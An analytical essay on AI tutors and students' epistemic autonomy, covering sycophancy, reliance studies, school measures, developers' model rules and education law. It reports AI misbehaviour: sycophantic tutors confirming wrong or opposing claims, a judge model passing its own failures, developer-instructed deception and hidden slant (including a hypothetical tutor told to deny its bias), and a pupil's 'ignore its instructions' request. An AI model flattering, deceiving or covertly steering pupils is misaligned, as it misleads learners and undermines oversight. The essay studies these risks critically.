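Agreement of this kind harms autonomy because it gives the pupil false evidence. Suppose a pupil's claims about economics are right half the time, and a tutor always accepts the right ones. If the tutor never accepts a wrong claim, its agreement proves the pupil right. If it accepts 28.6% of wrong claims, the pupil is right only about 78% of the time when it agrees (0.5 ÷ 0.643). If it accepts all of them, its agreement is no evidence that the pupil is right. But the pupil hears the same friendly confirmation in each case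 and cannot tell how reliable it is.

Contested questions are harder because the tutor has no correct answer to defend. If one pupil says the minimum wage should obviously rise, another says the opposite, and the tutor congratulates both, it has not pushed either towards its own view. But each pupil now thinks that a knowledgeable source has examined the question and agreed, and neither has heard a serious objection. Pupils become more confident without gaining better reasons, whether the tutor pressures them until its insistence replaces their own reasons or flatters them and leaves them with whatever they picked up from their parents or a video.

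The flattered pupils would probably report that they felt free and respected, which is another reason to distrust self-reports. But a tutor should sometimes concede. If a pupil points out that a study covered only restaurants, the tutor should admit that the study's conclusion may not hold for factories. Testers could compare how often the tutor concedes when a pupil gives a reason and when the pupil merely insists.

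Schools can't safely leave this check to the same model. When GPT-5.2 acted as one of the judges in the sycophancy test, it passed all 322 of its own replies that the final review counted as failures. Human reviewers also checked a sample of replies that both AI judges had passed, and found failures in about a tenth of them. The test did not measure whether such replies leave real students with lasting misconceptions.

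Longer conversations may make tutors worse. When Hazra and colleagues tested 11 models in mathematics, physics and chemistry, one category of failure, poor teaching, rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer conversations. The longer conversations were designed to push the tutor gradually towards a mistake, so ordinary lessons should go better. Still, testing one reply at a time could miss much of the problem.

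### Reliance on tutors and the evidence on minors

A tutor can weaken a student's judgement even when it is right. Hazra and colleagues give the example of a student who has to solve 3*x* + 5 = 20 and asks whether *x* is 2. A good tutor suggests putting 2 into the equation to see if it works. A poor one replies that *x* is 5 and shows every step, so the student learns the answer but doesn't practise checking it. A tutor would do something similar on the minimum wage if it weighed the studies for the student and gave a balanced verdict. This worry applies to both neutral and directive tutors.

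Research on reliance has had mixed results and mostly measures test scores or writing skill. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics textbook. Students who could use an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it. Those who had the tutor throughout seemed to do better than those who had to read alone for the first ten minutes, although the difference could be due to chance. The gains were concentrated among students who started with less knowledge and those who were better at managing their own work.

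So making pupils think first, as Naaman does, may not help them learn facts from a textbook. It could still protect their opinions, which the experiment didn't measure.

In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, cited by Fischer and colleagues, practising mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 lowered students' scores in a later exam taken without it. This effect disappeared when the system prompt told the model to encourage active work instead of giving direct answers. In *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), most young adults surveyed thought that using AI makes people lazier and less capable, but the paper's experiments suggest that it can improve writing skill even though it reduces effort.

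*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a mathematics tutor called Goblins that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 middle schoolers. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Goblins may not have caused the difference, because more motivated pupils may have used it more. In a separate trial at the University of Maryland, 15 of 30 professors were randomly chosen to receive an AI assistant for their classes. The assistant reduced students' engagement and hurt their grades.

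Pupils could talk to Goblins through a cartoon avatar of their own teacher, which the researcher Jing Liu thinks helped to engage them. The avatar is harmless in a lesson on fractions, but in a lesson on euthanasia it might carry some of the teacher's authority, which Stenhouse's neutral chair tried to keep out of the discussion.

None of these studies of AI tutoring measured what minors believe about contested questions, or whether they judge evidence better or worse after months with a tutor. The 1973 busing experiment studied teenagers' opinions, but a person did the persuading. The experiments on labels, disclosed instructions and tone all tested adults, and none followed them for a school year. Fifteen-year-olds may respond differently. They may know less about the issue and argue back less, or they may be quicker than their parents to notice when a chatbot is promoting a view.

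### What a school could measure

A school can look for signs of trouble without waiting for a national trial. It could use the measures below in a series of lessons on raising the minimum wage to $15, randomly assigning some classes to the tutor under test and others to a tutor set up to be balanced.

| Measure | What happens | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Pupils rate the policy from 0 to 100 before the lessons. A month after the last one, they rate it again and then try to recall their first rating | Opinions have moved, but pupils remember having thought so all along |
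| Opposing case | Pupils write the best case for the answer they reject | Supporters of that answer don't recognise it as theirs |
| Other sources | The tutor gives a figure for job losses, and pupils have 20 minutes online to decide whether to rely on it | Pupils ask only the tutor, or open only what it recommends |
| Revision | Pupils read either a sound or a badly flawed study that contradicts their view | They dismiss both kinds, or give in to both |
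| Tutor's firmness | A teacher posing as a pupil insists that no study has ever found job losses | The tutor agrees |
| Self-report | Pupils rate how freely they made up their minds | Ratings are high although other results are poor |

Suppose a pupil rates the policy at 70 before the lessons and 45 a month after them, but remembers her first rating as 50. Her rating has fallen by 25 points, but she is aware of a fall of only 5. This doesn't prove that the tutor manipulated her, because people also misremember their old beliefs after changing their minds for good reasons. It would be more worrying if she also dismissed a sound study supporting a higher wage, and if her classmates did so more often than pupils who had used the balanced tutor.

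A tutor can also change many opinions and still do well on these measures. If most pupils in a class shifted their opinions by 20 points but could explain the case they had rejected, checked the tutor's figures elsewhere and changed their minds again when they read a good study, the tutor would have done little harm to their judgement. A class whose average opinion stayed the same could do much worse, for instance if the tutor had agreed with every pupil.

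One class is too small for a reliable comparison, so schools would have to combine results. They should also let pupils answer under random codes that teachers can't trace. A pupil who thinks the teacher will see a rating may give the one the teacher seems to want, and schools don't need a record of which pupils oppose the minimum wage.

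## Rules for tutors in developers' documents and in law

If a school's tests showed that its AI tutor had pushed pupils towards one answer, the school would want to know whether anyone had broken a rule. Companies that make AI models publish rules for how the models should behave. Some countries also restrict one-sided political teaching, usually under rules written with human teachers in mind.

### Who can instruct an OpenAI model

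OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It published the first version in May 2024 and the eighth on 29 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). Every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level wins if two of them conflict:

1. Root: fixed rules from OpenAI that no instruction in a conversation can override.
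2. System: rules that OpenAI can vary, for instance by product or by the user's age.
3. Developer: instructions from the company or school that builds on the model.
4. User: requests from the person using it, and defaults that a user or developer can explicitly change.
5. Guideline: defaults that the context alone can override.

A pupil's instructions therefore rank below those of whoever set up the tutor. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives an example in which a developer tells a maths tutor to give a ninth-grade pupil hints but no solutions. When the pupil tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, OpenAI wants the tutor to go on giving hints.

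Putting the developer's instruction above the pupil's request is reasonable in algebra, where granting the request would defeat the purpose of the lesson. But the same ranking also puts a developer's instruction to argue against raising the minimum wage above a pupil's request to hear both sides.

OpenAI gives developers "broad latitude" partly because it expects developers who restrict users too much to lose them to competitors. That protects an adult who can switch to another product, but not a pupil whose school requires the tutor. OpenAI also says that people can always use ChatGPT, where it promises to be more open about the rules. But a pupil would only think to check the tutor's answers there if she already suspected it.

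### The developer's agenda

In the 2025 text, OpenAI told its models never to steer a user in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". Its definition of steering included hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, as a one-sided tutor does. But the words "of its own" limit the rule to aims that come from the model, so it might cover latent bias but doesn't cover a slant that the developer has asked for.

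OpenAI had a separate rule that models should be objective. On factual questions such as whether the Earth is flat, they should give the answer with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as "Should euthanasia be legal?", they should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI made an exception for grave violations of human rights, so models should plainly call slavery and genocide wrong.

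These rules would produce a tutor much like the one that defenders of neutrality want. However, objectivity was only a user-level default, which developers could override. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the policy of favouring disadvantaged groups in admissions or hiring, and a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action. OpenAI approves a reply that says "No" and gives an argument, and marks a neutral reply as a violation. A developer who gave a tutor the same kind of instruction about the minimum wage would have a one-sided tutor.

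OpenAI had a stricter rule for ChatGPT itself. Other companies that customise it must not introduce biases that undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. A pupil who moves from ChatGPT to a school's tutor built on the same model could therefore lose this protection.

One root rule does restrict developers by forbidding models to produce content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person or demographic group. In OpenAI's example, a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may give him general arguments for the opponent and information relevant to his interests, but it may not tailor the persuasion to him. By the same rule, a tutor could make the general case against a higher minimum wage but shouldn't build it around a pupil's worry that her parents' shop will close.

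The rule would probably not make a tutor much less persuasive, because personalisation made little difference in the Levers study. It also covers only political views. A tutor might not break it by using a grandparent's death to persuade a pupil that euthanasia is immoral, if it didn't mention the law.

### Whether the developer has to tell the learner

OpenAI conceded in the affirmative-action example that the user may not know about the developer's instruction, and its models keep the wording of system prompts private by default.

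However, under another rule in the 2025 text, a model should not quietly apply an instruction in a way that misleads the user. If a developer has told it to use only metric units and someone asks for the distance to the Sun in miles, it should say that it can't answer in miles before giving the figure in kilometres. A tutor instructed to argue one side might similarly have to say that it can't give a balanced answer. But OpenAI exempted instructions that the developer marks as confidential, and its approved reply on affirmative action contains no such statement.

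Honesty was also a default that a developer could explicitly override. In one example, a company doesn't want customers to know that its chatbot, Fred, is built on GPT-4, so Fred should say it isn't sure when a user asks. OpenAI warned that misleading people in this way may break its usage policies and that OpenAI may act against the developer's account. The model could therefore go along with the deception, and OpenAI would have to enforce its policies afterwards.

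Under the 2025 text, a developer could give a tutor a political slant and hide it from pupils, and the model might not refuse. Those pupils would lack the protection that disclosing the instructions gave people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

### The October 2026 version

OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

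The value most relevant to tutors is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to the competence reading of epistemic autonomy. 日本時事新聞 reports that when a request conflicts with a skill the user wants to learn, the model should briefly explain the trade-off, then let the user decide whether to hand over the task or work on it together. For example, if a pupil asked for a verdict on the minimum wage, a tutor could offer to go through the studies with her first.

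However, the new version does not seem to close the gap for developers. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise be objective, and that users and developers can still change most of the rules. The guidance on agency that OpenAI added is also a default.

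OpenAI also has principles for users aged 13 to 17, which now form part of the rules on harm. The extra requirements that 日本時事新聞 describes concern safety, such as involving a trusted adult. An August 2026 update covered how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*). The change on false premises could help a tutor when a pupil starts from a mistake about Dutch euthanasia law, but neither change addresses one-sided teaching.

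### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's constitution also ranks the company above developers and developers above users, though Claude is meant to use judgement rather than apply the ranking mechanically. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic's approach may make it harder for developers to predict what Claude will do with an unusual instruction.

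On politics, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people with opposing views. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded words and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If asked, it can say that it has an opinion but decline to share it. Anthropic applies this reticence mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if people don't want to hear it.

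This is close to Dearden and Hand's epistemic criterion. Hand would still object if Claude withheld a decisively supported answer to a moral question just because the subject was divisive.

Claude should also be able to make the best case for a view it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold it would accept. Sway's quizzes use the same standard. Anthropic does not count persuasive writing or arguing a side as lying when the user has set up the task, because its honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions.

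Anthropic also allows some one-sided tutors, because developers can change Claude's even-handed defaults. The main difference from OpenAI's 2025 text is that developers can't switch off Claude's honesty. Claude may refuse to reveal its system prompt, but it should not lie to users or manipulate them. Anthropic's definition of deception includes creating false impressions through true statements or selective framing.

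The tutor that described five studies finding job losses and left out the other 15 would probably satisfy Anthropic's rule if it said it was giving the case against a higher minimum wage. It would break the rule if it let the pupil believe the five studies were typical. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, letting the pupil believe this would by default also count as misleading the user, but the developer could have instructed the tutor to do it.

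Anthropic does not require Claude to volunteer every instruction a developer gives it. Claude should normally offer information that a user would want, but a developer's legitimate business reasons can outweigh this. A tutor might therefore favour one side openly enough to avoid deceiving anyone and still never show the pupil the developer's instructions.

The constitution also asks Claude to protect people's epistemic autonomy, and Anthropic worries about dependence as well as manipulation. Relying on a trustworthy source, such as a good encyclopaedia or doctor, can be healthy if the trust depends on whether the source deserves it. That is nearly Scanlon's condition for relying on someone else's judgement. As a test for manipulation, Anthropic suggests that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. A school could apply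 the same test to its system prompt before giving the tutor to pupils.

### Google and xAI

Under Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app, Gemini should present several points of view on divisive political subjects unless the user asks for a particular one. These guidelines describe Google's own app. A developer who builds a tutor on a Gemini model has to follow Google's prohibited use policy, which bans deceptive claims about government and democratic processes but does not require balance.

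xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the unauthorised change of May 2025. Outsiders could therefore read a line, added that July, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. They could also see xAI remove it after Grok praised Hitler. Publication makes this kind of instruction much easier to find, but what xAI publishes are the prompts for its own chatbot. A ministry or company that builds a tutor on Grok writes another prompt, which the public may never see.

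### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six makers against more than 100 statements from the makers' published rules. It generated prompts to test each statement and had the makers' models judge the answers. Compliance differed by up to 20% between makers. Newer models have replaced many of those tested, and a model judging its own maker's products may miss the same errors they do.

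Even a low failure rate adds up over a school year. If a tutor breaks its maker's rule on balance in 5% of the replies where the rule applies, and these failures are independent, a pupil who receives 40 replies covered by the rule has only about a 13% chance of seeing no failures (0.95⁴⁰). A single unbalanced reply is unlikely to do much harm, but a school can't rely on the maker's promise alone to conclude that its tutor is balanced.

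### Rules for human teachers

English law has restricted political teaching since 1986, when Margaret Thatcher's government introduced the rules that are now sections 406 and 407 of the Education Act 1996. Section 406 requires local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in the teaching of any subject. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views when political issues come up. Both sections cover schools maintained by local authorities, and similar standards apply to academies and private schools.

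The High Court interpreted both sections in 2007, after the government decided to send Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* to secondary schools. Stewart Dimmock, a parent and school governor, sued. Mr Justice Burton took "partisan" to mean one-sided and found that the film promoted political views, although he considered its main scientific claims broadly right. He listed nine points where it departed from mainstream science. Schools could still show it, because the government had agreed to send teachers guidance that put those points in context.

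Burton's reasoning applies well to AI tutors. He distinguished promoting a partisan view from presenting one, so a school can use one-sided material if the teaching around it is fair. He also read "balanced" as fair and dispassionate, which does not require equal time for both sides. A tutor would not have to give denial that the climate is warming as much space as climate science.

Section 407 may not cover homework. It applies to pupils while they are at school or taking part in activities that the school organises, and a pupil who uses the school's tutor at home may be doing neither. Section 406 might still apply if the tutor counts as part of the school's teaching, but no court seems to have decided whether it does.

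Germany relies on a professional agreement. In 1976, after years of conflict between left-wing and conservative educators, the political education agency of Baden-Württemberg invited both camps to a conference in the town of Beutelsbach. They never voted on a text. Hans-Georg Wehling, who worked for the agency, wrote down what he thought they agreed on, under a title that ended in a question mark. Teachers across Germany now treat these three principles as a professional standard:

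- Teachers must not overwhelm pupils with a desired opinion and so prevent them from forming their own judgement.
- Teachers must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics.
- Pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and to look for ways of influencing it.

Wehling drew the line between teaching and indoctrination at the first principle, which forbids overwhelming a pupil by any means. That would include the sheer volume of a tutor's replies, so the principle applies well to a tutor that always has another one. A German school could reasonably cite it when asking for a tutor with shorter and slower answers.

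The second principle is similar to the behavioural criterion, but only disagreement among scholars and politicians counts. Because it includes politicians, it is open to the same objection as Hess and McAvoy's test of political authenticity.

The Beutelsbach principles allow teachers to share their opinions. In 2018 the far-right party Alternative for Germany set up a website in Hamburg where pupils and parents could report teachers for breaches of neutrality. Many educators replied that the principles require teachers to be fair and to present controversial issues as controversial, and that teachers have a duty to defend the constitution's democratic values. By the same reasoning, an AI tutor could defend free elections while staying balanced about the competing parties.

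### Rules for AI in schools

England's Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025 and expanded them into product safety standards a year later. The standards are for suppliers and schools, and include requirements on filtering harmful content and protecting pupils' data. The expanded version also covers children's cognitive development and manipulation. Products should encourage pupils to think before giving them full answers, and should not flatter, deceive or pressure them.

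These standards would help stop a sycophantic tutor from congratulating two pupils on opposite opinions. They don't define a balanced lesson on the minimum wage, so a head teacher would still have to consult the Education Act for that.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. For the ban in Article 5 to apply to a tutor, four things have to be true:

1. The tutor uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
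2. Those techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, but it too applies only if there is distorted behaviour and significant harm. Both bans would probably cover a chatbot that tricked a child into a dangerous stunt. They are poorly suited to a biased tutor, because a pupil whose opinion of the minimum wage has moved 9 points may not have made any decision, and it would be hard to prove that the change had harmed anyone. The European Commission's guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy.

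The Act classes some educational systems as high-risk, including those that grade pupils or use the results to steer their learning. Their makers have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight, but don't have to ensure political balance. Another article requires chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI, but the labelling experiments give little reason to expect this to make a tutor less persuasive.

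### Four requests

Suppose four developers write system prompts for tutors that fifteen-year-olds will use.

- A debate coach argues against a $15 minimum wage, and the pupil knows that it's an exercise.
- A Catholic school's catechism tutor openly teaches Church doctrine as true, including that euthanasia is wrong.
- A ministry's civics tutor praises the government's record whenever a pupil asks about it.
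- A company sells a civics tutor as neutral but secretly tells it to favour one party, and to deny this if a pupil asks.

The table shows how each text would probably apply. The OpenAI entry uses the 2025 wording except where the newer version is known to differ.

| Text | Debate coach | Catechism tutor | Praise for the government | Secret party tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Permits | Permits | Leaves mostly open | Forbids targeted manipulation; leaves the rest to usage policies |
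| Claude's constitution | Permits | Permits | Forbids misleading praise; leaves honest praise open | Forbids |
| Education Act 1996 | Permits if pupils also hear the other side | Leaves doctrine open; requires balance on political issues | Forbids | Forbids |
| Beutelsbach Consensus | Permits if pupils also hear the other side | Leaves open, since it concerns political education | Forbids | Forbids |
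| English product safety standards | Leave open | Leave open | Leave open | Forbid deceiving pupils |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Permits | Permits unless manipulative and harmful | Leaves open unless manipulative and harmful | Forbids only if significant harm is likely |

**The debate coach** is the easiest case. OpenAI's models should generally argue any side on request, and Anthropic's honesty rules don't apply to a debate that the user has set up. If the coach runs on an OpenAI model, it still must not tailor political persuasion to the pupil. An English or German school would also need to make sure the pupil heard the case for $15, and having the pupil and coach swap sides would achieve this.

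The English standards are less clear, because a debate coach is meant to put pressure on a pupil. A school could argue that a pupil who has agreed to the exercise is practising how to resist persuasion, and that the standard targets products that manipulate pupils without their agreement.

Whether Claude can honestly act as a catechism tutor depends on what the pupil understands. Anthropic lets Claude answer within a framework that is clear from the context, so it can explain what a doctrine means to believers without endorsing it. But if the school added "never concede a point", that instruction could require Claude to lie. For example, a pupil might sincerely ask whether any serious philosopher defends euthanasia, and Claude could not honestly say no. The 2025 Model Spec would discourage the same lie, but the school could override that default.

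In England, Catholic schools can teach religion according to their faith, but whether the law should allow euthanasia is a political issue. A tutor there could therefore teach that the Church condemns euthanasia, but the school would have to give a balanced account of the legal debate. Germany's constitution makes religious instruction an ordinary subject in most state schools and requires it to follow the churches' principles, so the Beutelsbach consensus applies more naturally to politics lessons. A pupil who uses one tutor for both subjects may not notice that different rules apply to each.

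**The state's civics tutor** might avoid a disclosure rule in OpenAI's 2025 text. If a local law required changes to the model's answers, the model had to tell users in every reply what kind of information had been removed and identify anything added. Developers couldn't cancel this system-level rule. But if a ministry passed no law and simply wrote "praise the government's record" in the system prompt, it would look like any other developer choosing a point of view, and the pupil might see no notice.

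OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people on a large scale or to erode participation in civic life, and Mowshowitz found this commitment unchanged in 2026. Persistent praise of the government in every school in a country might break that promise, though OpenAI would have to decide where civic education ends. Claude has a further reason to refuse, because Anthropic asks it not to help anyone gain or keep power illegitimately, for instance by depriving citizens of accurate information. Claude could still truthfully tell pupils that unemployment had fallen, but it could not hide a corruption scandal from pupils who asked about the government's record.

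The English and German rules for teachers are clearer. Section 406 puts the duty on the head teacher, the governing body and the local authority, so a head would have to reject such a tutor even if it came from the government. The Beutelsbach consensus would rule it out because citizens and parties dispute a government's record in every election. In a country without such rules, a school would depend largely on the model's maker to refuse.

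**The secret party tutor** breaks more of these rules than any of the others, but the rules would stop it at different points. Claude should refuse to deny having instructions or to mislead pupils about the parties. An OpenAI model under the 2025 text should refuse to target a particular pupil's political views. But it might still slant its general explanations if the developer had marked the prompt as confidential and told the model to lie about it. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit political campaigning, so the company could close the developer's account once it found out.

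European law might not prohibit this tutor either, although it is plainly deceptive. A regulator would have to show that the tutor distorted a decision and was likely to cause significant harm, which could be hard because most fifteen-year-olds can't vote. The AI Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but this places duties on the provider rather than banning the system. A developer could also claim that a tutor for children isn't meant to influence votes.

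English parents would have a stronger case under sections 406 and 407 if they could prove what the tutor was doing. Dimmock could watch Gore's film before going to court, but a parent whose child had a secretly biased tutor would have only that child's conversations, too few to reveal a slight bias. None of these texts clearly gives parents a right to read the system prompt.
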